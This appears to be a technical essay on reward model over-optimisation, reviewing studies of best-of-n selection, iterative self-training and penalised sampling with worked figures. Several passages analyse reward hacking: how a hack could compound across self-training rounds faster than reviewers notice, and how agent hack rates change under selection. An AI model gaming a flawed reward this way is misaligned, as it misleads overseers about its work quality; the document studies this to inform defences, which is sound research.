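One of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' counterexamples, restated with round numbers, has a good action that succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, and a bad action that succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Conditioning on success chooses each action half the time. This falls far short of the best policy, which always chooses the good action, but it raises the success rate to 50%, from 18% for the policy that produced the data.

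The chi-squared limit also restricts rare actions much more strictly than a KL limit does. If an action has a probability of one in a million, a KL divergence of 0.04 nats allows that probability to rise to about 1 in 190, while a chi-squared divergence of 0.04 allows only about 1 in 5,000. The order-2 Rényi divergence that Zhang and colleagues use against heavy tails equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$.

These guarantees apply to whatever is defined as success. When rewards are numbers, companies often define success as exceeding a threshold, and Russo shows that this can help or hurt. In one example, the data contain 100 equally common actions. One reliably gives a reward of about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often give rewards close to 0 or 1. The table assumes that those 99 have the same reward distribution.

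| What counts as success | How often the policy takes the reliable action |
|---|---|
| No conditioning | 1.0% |
| Each run counts with probability equal to its reward | 1.8% |
| Reward above 0.8 | 3.0% |
| Reward above 0.99 | 0.24% |

A threshold of 0.8 picks out the reliable action better than the reward itself does, but a threshold of 0.99 favours the volatile actions, so the policy again depends on luck. When text is scored deterministically, exact conditioning on a threshold can't lower the average score in this way, though it can still select for errors in the score.

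Russo also bounds the effect of imperfect training. If the network's expected loss on successful texts exceeds the minimum by $\Delta$ nats per text, its success rate differs from that of the exact policy by at most $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$. An excess of 0.02 nats per text allows a difference of 10 percentage points. An excess of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats over 500 tokens, which allows a difference of 50 points. A network with a very small excess loss per token can therefore still behave quite differently from the selected samples.

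### A policy that learns from its own runs

A model that imitates past runs can't do much better than they did, so Sam Marks proposed an online version. The model learns from human runs, generates new runs conditioned on high reward, and continues training on both. The target can be a fixed reward, such as 100, or a percentile of the rewards in the accumulated data, such as the top 5%, whose threshold rises as performance improves. Marks preferred the percentile, which makes the policy a quantilizer with a moving base distribution. He was more nervous about a third option, drawing the target reward $R$ with probability proportional to $P(R)e^{R}$, which reproduces the exponential tilt if the conditioning is exact.

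Marks argued that new kinds of reward hacking would spread slowly under a percentile target. If the store holds 10,000 runs and one contains a hack that earned an enormous reward, the top 5% consists of that run and 499 without the hack. A policy that switched to the hack would predict those 499 very badly, so training should make the hack only slightly more common, and people should have time to notice it.

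A critic replied that a single run could be enough to make a capable network switch to the hack at once. Such a network learns how its environment works, the critic argued, so one reward of 10,000 among scores near 100 would show that much higher rewards exist, and the network might revise its estimate of a top-5% result. The critic also thought that larger models increasingly plan implicitly and that imitators behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Marks answered that the company computes the target from the stored runs, so the network doesn't have to estimate it, and that the network is trained to behave like past runs with a given reward, not to maximise the chance of getting that reward.

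Marks is right about exact conditioning on the first update, since the hack would appear in 1 new run in 500. But it wouldn't necessarily spread slowly. If the new runs replace the whole store each round and the hack always ranks at the top, its share grows 20-fold per round, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, then 1 in 25, then 4 in 5. Reviewers would have perhaps two rounds to catch it. With 10,000 runs per round, the first would contain about 20 hacks and the second about 400.

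Marks suggested keeping a fixed share of human runs in the store, perhaps half. This slows the growth of hacks only to 10-fold per round. After three rounds, hacks make up 10% of the store and the entire top 5%, so the next policy always hacks. The hack would die out only if the policy's own runs made up less than 5% of the store. A fixed target of exactly 100 is safer because a run that earns 10,000 never matches it, but it doesn't protect against a hack that earns 100.

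### Repeated rounds add up

The same compounding happens when a company repeatedly trains a model to imitate its own best-of-$n$ winners. If a share $F$ of the original model's drafts score at most $r$, then the best of $n$ drafts scores at most $r$ with probability $F^n$. If training reproduces the winners' distribution exactly, a single draft from the new model also scores at most $r$ with probability $F^n$, and the best of $n$ such drafts does so with probability $(F^n)^n = F^{n^2}$. After $k$ rounds of training, the exponent for a single draft is $n^k$, so the model's drafts have the same distribution as best-of-$n^k$ winners from the original model.

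Ten rounds at $n = 4$ are therefore equivalent to taking the best of $4^{10}$ (about a million) samples. Each round's model is only 0.64 nats from the previous one, but the final model is 12.9 nats from the original. A company that limits the divergence of each round and never compares the final model with the original would miss most of the change. The next table tracks a kind of bad reply that occurs once in a million drafts and always gets the highest score.

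| Rounds at $n = 4$ | Equivalent best-of-$n$ | Share of bad replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.0004% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 6% |
| 9 | 262,144 | 23% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 65% |
| 11 | 4,194,304 | 98% |

Each round of best-of-4 training can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of 4 relative to the latest model, so the increases can compound over rounds. Repeated training can therefore select as strongly as picking the best of a million drafts, which would be impractical to do for every reply.

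Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) developed BOND, a method that works this way. It trains a model to match the best-of-$n$ distribution of an "anchor" model, then makes the trained model the new anchor and repeats. The training objective mixes the two directions of KL divergence to avoid spreading probability too widely or concentrating it too narrowly. Like best-of-$n$, BOND uses only the ranking of the drafts, and Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes it more robust to reward hacking than ordinary training on human ratings.

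Sessa and colleagues tested repeated best-of-$n$ training on a summarisation task, with $n$ of 2 and 4 and a new anchor every 1,000 training steps. They also trained models to match best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16 directly. The directly trained models stopped improving, soonest for the smallest $n$. The repeatedly trained models kept gaining reward, faster at $n = 4$ than at $n = 2$. At a given KL divergence from the original model, both approaches reached about the same average log percentile. This supports the compounding argument for typical outputs. But training estimated each draft's percentile from only 16 samples. A draft at the 99th percentile beats all 16 about 85% of the time, so training could hardly distinguish it from a one-in-a-million draft.

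Whether a rare reply becomes common over successive rounds depends on when training first samples it. With 10,000 prompts per round and four drafts for each, the first round has about a 4% chance of including the one-in-a-million reply. If the reply never appears, training can't reinforce it directly, although reinforcing similar replies might make it more likely. If it appears once and is selected, it makes up 1 in 10,000 of the training examples, and a network that reproduced that share would make it a hundred times more common in a single round instead of four times. The reply has about an 11% chance of appearing in the first three rounds, early enough for the remaining rounds to make it the usual reply. Two training runs with identical settings could therefore produce very different models, depending on which drafts they sampled early.

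## What language models show as selection gets stronger

The effect of selection can be calculated from the distributions of true reward and error. Nobody knows these distributions for a language model, so researchers select increasingly strongly on a proxy reward and measure the true reward of the outputs. Gao and colleagues published the first large study of this kind in 2022, and much of the later work copies its design.

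### A large scoring model in place of the truth

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used it to score pairs of replies to everyday instructions and labelled the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised the replies of a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters for the proxy reward, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

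The gold reward first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. $\alpha$ is lower than the slope of the proxy reward, which Gao and colleagues attribute to regressional Goodhart. They attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to extremal Goodhart. They found the curves by trial and error rather than deriving them, but the best-of-n curve, which they chose using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

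The best-of-n curve is a parabola in $d$, so the gain falls to zero at twice the peak's distance, which is four times its KL divergence. If the peak is at $n = 100$, for example, the gain declines slowly as $n$ increases further, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

| $n$ | KL, nats | Gold gain, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 100% |
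| 1,000 | 5.9 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 56% |
| 5 million | 14.5 | 0% |

A company that set $n$ to ten times its best value would therefore lose little quality on average. This supports the view that selecting with a flawed reward does little harm, at least to average quality.

Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so selection could go further before the gold reward fell. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, while training four times on the same comparisons didn't. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter model that wrote the outputs with a 6-billion-parameter one raised the starting quality and left less to gain, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

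Results on individual prompts are much less orderly than the averages. For example, a 12-million-parameter proxy chose answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At $n = 10$ it chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From $n = 100$ to 1,000 it chose a sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. At $n = 30{,}000$ it chose a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge answer.

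### Reinforcement learning moves further

Reinforcement learning had a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. Doubling $n$ adds about 0.7 nats to best-of-n's divergence. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods' results were more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy reward. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

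An exponential tilt diverges less from the original model than any other policy with the same average proxy reward. The trained models diverged much further, so they were not close to the ideal tilt and had changed in ways the reward didn't require. They also weren't a direct test of the claim that selection and penalised training produce the same shift, because most of the runs had no KL penalty.

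In the runs that used a KL penalty, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but left the gold reward about the same, so the additional proxy reward was all error. The penalty affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also used their curve to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during training. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, and the constants stay the same, the gold reward at distance $d$ increases by $\beta d \log k$. At the distance where a single round peaks, the gold reward is $\beta d$, so four rounds would multiply it by $1 + \log 4$, or about 2.4. They didn't test this extrapolation, and it can't hold for very large $k$.

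*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgements of the answers as the gold reward. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted the resulting win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but didn't prevent over-optimisation.

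### Where more samples begin to hurt

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the point at which over-optimisation begins the *hacking threshold*. For best-of-n it depends only on how the average true reward $v(u)$ varies with the proxy reward's percentile $u$, written as a fraction. The threshold is the $n$ at which

$$\int_0^1 v(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0,$$

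because the left-hand side is the rate at which the average true reward changes with $n$.

Suppose a draft's true reward equals its percentile, except that the top share $s$ of drafts are worthless. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,(1-s)^{n+1},$$

which is highest when $n$ is about $1/\sqrt{s}$.

| Worthless share at the top | Best $n$ | True reward at that $n$ | True reward at $n = 1{,}000$ |
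|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 0.62 | practically 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.81 | 0.00004 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

In the last row, only about 1% of batches of 100 drafts contain a worthless one. Yet more samples already do more harm than good, because at $n = 100$ one more draft raises the winner's percentile by only about 1 part in 10,000, too little to offset the added risk. A company that waited for bad winners to become common would stop well past the point where more samples start to do harm.

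Khalaf and colleagues argue that as selection gets stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They state this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but the claim also requires that the true reward change direction at most once along the proxy's ranking. Suppose that drafts between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy's ranking, and those in the top 1%, have a true reward of 1, and all others have a true reward of 0. The average true reward is 0.41 for a single draft, 0.63 at $n = 3$, 0.29 at $n = 25$ and 0.99 at $n = 500$. A company that stopped at the first peak would miss the better results at large $n$, and a company that saw the reward still rising at one $n$ could not assume there was only one peak to find.

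The HedgeTune algorithm finds the threshold from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. Getting the true scores requires some access to the true reward, such as an expensive judge that the company can afford to use once. HedgeTune can also tune *best-of-Poisson*, a variant with a random number of drafts. When the reward is the percentile, this variant comes within 0.007 nats of the exponential tilt with the same average reward. This is further evidence that selection can approximate ideal penalised training.

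The first test of the approach used 60,000 summaries of a single text and a true reward designed to fall as the proxy reward rose among the top-scoring outputs. When this reversal affected only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from $n \approx 50$ onwards.

A more realistic test used small proxy models with 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons from a larger reward model. In some versions, 25% of the labels were wrong. The test used the proxies to select from 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Some runs had a clear threshold, and tuning kept the true reward near its peak. In others, selecting by the proxy lowered the true reward from the start, so it was best not to select at all. The threshold therefore depends on the reward model and the prompts, and a company can't rely on a safe $n$ from someone else's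 experiment.

### How much more data helps

A proxy trained on more comparisons should withstand more selection, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, estimate how much more. In their theoretical model, each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. If the company has $M$ comparisons and its policy diverges from the reference by $K$ nats on average, the gain in gold reward is at most

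$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from $K$ is the gain from tilting toward a normally distributed reward until the divergence reaches $K$ nats. The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Even a perfect ranking can't do better than the best relevant response, whose reward is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above average.

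With $p = 1\%$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the second limit from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations. Another 500-fold increase would add only 1.3 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence of about $\log(pM)$ nats, which for best-of-n means that n can grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward. Proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. When the labels were accurate, the highest average gold reward a proxy reached at any $n$ grew closely in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ between 0.970 and 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit).

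The $R^2$ was between 0.947 and 0.963 with noisy labels, a third of which disagreed with the gold model's ranking. For the smallest proxy, the data can't distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, but they rule out growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ in every setting. The evidence that more comparisons help less and less is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

The theory doesn't explain why gold reward falls after its peak. Its ideal proxy scores each response at the average gold reward that the comparisons imply, so a selected response is on average as good as its proxy score. Selecting harder with such a proxy eventually stops raising average gold reward but never lowers it. The decline in experiments must come from trained proxies falling short of that ideal, such as by scoring unfamiliar answers too high.

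Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiments with an exponential tilt in place of best-of-n and found almost the same fits, which suggests that the two methods are interchangeable over the range they tested. But their tilt only reweighted the same 8,192 answers, so it could not diverge from uniform sampling by more than $\log 8{,}192$, or about 9 nats. It also could not produce answers too rare to appear in the sample, and the two methods are most likely to differ on those answers.

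The gold scores that Aouad and colleagues plotted for four prompts bear on the dispute about tails. They were skewed to the left, so very bad answers were more extreme than very good ones. If true quality has an upper tail this short, error must account for more of an extreme proxy score than it would if quality were normally distributed. Four prompts are too few to establish this in general.

### A limit that does not depend on the number of samples

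In best-of-n, $n$ controls both how many good drafts the company is likely to find and how strongly it selects for errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate the two. Their analysis starts from the reward model's typical error $\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square error on outputs of the reference policy. For any policy $q$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

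$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[|\text{error}|\big] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C(q)}, \qquad C(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

The quantity $C(q)$ is the average factor by which the policy's outputs have become more likely. For best-of-n it is $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about $n/2$. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, best-of-100 has an average error of at most 0.14. At $n = 5{,}000$ the bound reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

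Huang and colleagues call the same quantity *coverage*, $C$, when $q$ is the good policy the company would like to match. If a model solves a problem in one try out of 50, and the target is the model's own distribution over correct solutions, coverage is 50. They prove that no selection method can always get within $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ of the target's true reward, even with unlimited samples. A slightly inaccurate reward model can therefore reliably identify good answers only if the reference policy already gives them reasonable probability.

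Best-of-n can match this limit, up to a logarithmic factor, if no single output is much more likely under the target than under the reference policy. Without this stricter condition, the best bound that any choice of $n$ can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ instead of $\varepsilon$.

Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, samples from

$$q(y) = \pi(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

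where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of selection and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the optimal policy when training penalises the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence, and it has the same form as the best policy under Zhang and colleagues' order-2 Rényi penalty. It too keeps the one-in-a-million freak reply from the earlier example rare, at about 1 in 49,000 when $\beta = 1$. The company uses a batch of drafts to estimate $\lambda$, then accepts drafts at random with probabilities proportional to their weights and sends the first one accepted. Extra drafts make the sampling more accurate but don't change the target distribution.

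Huang and colleagues compared this rule with best-of-8,192 on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using the correctness of the final answer as the true reward. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over the reference model, Phi-3-Mini, on school-level problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH).

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, pessimism |
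|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 on GSM8K and 4 on MATH, so many of the differences between the two rules could be due to chance. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ but fixed $n$ at a high value. They attribute the small differences to the answers being simply right or wrong. In that case, they argue, the ordinary and stricter coverage conditions coincide, and best-of-n should do nearly as well as any rule.

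Choosing a better reward model mattered more than choosing a better selection rule. Across all three sets of questions, best-of-8,192 improved on the reference model in 10 of the 12 combinations. This is evidence against the view that extreme scores are mostly worthless, at least for questions with checkable answers and selection of up to 8 nats. The clearest exception is the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where pessimism removed the harm but didn't add a significant gain.

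### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A limit on the whole distribution treats all rare answers alike, including good ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features, using ordinary answers only. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The rule is to choose the answer with the highest

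$$\hat r(y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(y) - T(y)\rVert^2,$$

where $T(y)$ is the reward model's features, $P(y)$ is the small network's prediction and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

They tested the rule on answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the OASST reward model and $n$ up to 512. The small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems, so the other two sets of questions also tested whether the penalty works on new material. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any $n$, followed by the accuracy at $n = 512$.

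| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at $n = 512$ by 9.6 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 15.5% is a relative gain, and it compares the best result with the penalty at any $n$ to the result without it at $n = 512$. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer would have worked best.

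These results support one part of the pessimistic view and cast doubt on another. The reward model's errors were concentrated among unfamiliar answers, as extremal Goodhart predicts. A penalty for unfamiliarity reduced these errors, which it could not have done if they had been independent of everything else about an answer. But accuracy on BigBench-Hard fell to 1.7% at a KL divergence of only about 5.2 nats, so the harm didn't require extremely rare outputs or enormous scores.

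That collapse also shows the limits of the argument that best-of-n stays close to ordinary behaviour. Best-of-n limits how much more common a bad answer can become, but this helps only when bad answers are rare. If a model often gives wrong answers and the reward model prefers a certain kind of wrong answer, a factor of 512 is far more than enough for that kind to make up most of the selected outputs.

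In one example from GSM8K, the reward model ranked a long, methodical, but wrong answer to a question about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved that answer to 996th. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. The wrong laundry answer also didn't give its result in the required format, so some of the improvement may come from detecting bad formatting, which would be less useful for tasks without a fixed format.

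The method depends on what the small network learns to predict. When Yu and colleagues had it predict the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy at $n = 512$ never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the original method in the same experiment. Larger networks that predicted the reward model's features more accurately also did slightly worse at selection, apparently because they predicted the features of unusual answers well too. The penalty therefore needs a network that predicts well on ordinary answers and poorly on unusual ones, and lower prediction error alone doesn't show that a network does this.

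### Changing the rule with the distribution of scores

*Best-of-Tails*, the method of Hsu and colleagues, chooses for each prompt how strongly to favour high scores. It uses a family of weights that includes both the exponential tilt and the linear rule of inference-time pessimism:

$$w_\alpha(x) = \big[\max\{0,\ 1+(\alpha-1)x\}\big]^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where $x$ is the reward after shifting and scaling. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 this becomes $e^x$, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is $1+x$. The table shows how much difference the choice makes.

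| $\alpha$ | Weight at $x = 0$ | at $x = 2$ | at $x = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 1 | 7.4 | 485 million |
| 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 121 |
| 2 (linear) | 1 | 3 | 21 |

The method chooses between aggressive and cautious selection by estimating a tail index $\kappa$ from the scores of the sampled answers. With scores scaled between 0 and 1, it models the share of answers within $u$ of the maximum as $u^{1/\kappa}$. At $\kappa = 2$, about 32% of answers are within 0.1 of the top. At $\kappa = 0.1$, the share is 1 in 10 billion. Hsu and colleagues call the first case heavy-tailed and recommend caution, because an aggressive rule would select answers with extreme scores that may be badly wrong. In the second case, they recommend selecting aggressively, because a cautious rule would rarely find the few much better answers.

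They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, for a range of language models and reward models. This suggests that no single strength of selection suits every prompt. The results are weaker evidence about whether extreme scores are errors, because the method uses only the proxy reward. Two prompts can have identical scores even if the top answers are excellent for one and worthless for the other.

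Hsu and colleagues' definition also works poorly when there is a freak reply with a reward of 20. If the company divides all scores by the maximum, the ordinary replies lie between 0 and 0.1 and almost nothing is near the top. Under their definition, this is a light tail, for which they recommend aggressive selection. Clipping the reward before scaling it would avoid the problem.

### When the gold standard is also wrong

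Several of these experiments use another reward model as the "truth." Gao and colleagues point out that their design measures where the proxy disagrees with the gold model, but not where the gold model disagrees with people. In the riddle, for example, the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so the experiment counts the choice at $n = 30{,}000$ as an improvement. If both models learned to reward confident, detailed answers, selecting for that quality would raise both scores and look like success. Such experiments probably understate over-optimisation whenever the two models make the same mistakes.

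Huang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by checking final answers, but this works only for questions with a known answer. It also gives full marks to a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. Huang and colleagues expect the difference between best-of-n and their own rule to be larger for tasks that also require a correct proof.

Average true reward is also a poor guide to rare, very bad replies, because it can rise even as they become more likely. Aouad and colleagues evaluated about a million answers, 8,192 for each of 128 prompts. A harmful kind of reply that occurs once in a million answers would probably appear about once. Even if the proxy ranked it first, it would affect the average for only one prompt, and the researchers might mistake it for noise.

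The experiments also apply far less selection than the 30 nats in LawrenceC's argument for caution, even at best-of-60,000. The fitted curves may not hold at 30 nats, and Gao and colleagues expect them to fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward, which their own models were too weak to do.

Finally, most of the outputs were single answers of modest length. Aouad and colleagues, for example, allowed at most 1,024 tokens. The experiments scored each answer as a whole, so their averages don't show whether a higher score came from many slightly better steps or from one step that exploited the reward. Finding out would require step-by-step rewards for long runs, with and without selection.

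### Why a hacking rate is not a chance per sample

Agents typically have long runs, and a common way to measure their reward hacking is to try them on many scenarios and report how often they hack. That rate averages over scenarios that may differ greatly, so using it in the best-of-n formula as the probability of a hack in each sample can give a badly wrong result.

Suppose an agent hacks in 5% of its runs, with one run per scenario. The table shows three ways this could happen and what each implies for repeated runs of a single scenario, averaged over scenarios.

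| How the 5% arises | At least one hack in 10 runs | At least one hack in 100 runs | All 10 runs are hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5% chance in every scenario | 40% | 99% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Certain in 5% of scenarios, impossible in the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Certain in 4% of scenarios, about a 1% chance in the rest | 14% | 66% | 4% |

If the proxy reward always ranks hacks first, best-of-10 returns a hack whenever at least one of the 10 runs is a hack, whereas if it always ranks them last, all 10 must be hacks. A published hack rate of 5% could therefore become anything from almost zero to 40% after selection. This range assumes that hacks are equally likely in every scenario. If some scenarios produce more hacks than others and the average is still 5%, the range is narrower, so the assumption exaggerates both the danger of a bad reward and the benefit of a good one.

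The way testers count hacks also matters. Some testers give an agent several attempts at each scenario and count the scenario as hacked if any attempt was a hack. If 40% of scenarios count as hacked after 10 attempts each, anywhere from 4% to 40% of the individual attempts could have been hacks. A company also needs to know how the testers chose the scenarios, because a test that deliberately offers easy exploits will have a higher rate than ordinary work in which few exploits exist.

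To predict the effect of selection, testers would have to run each scenario many times and record both the proxy reward and whether each run was a hack. They could then apply best-of-n to the recorded runs and count the hacks among the runs it selects.
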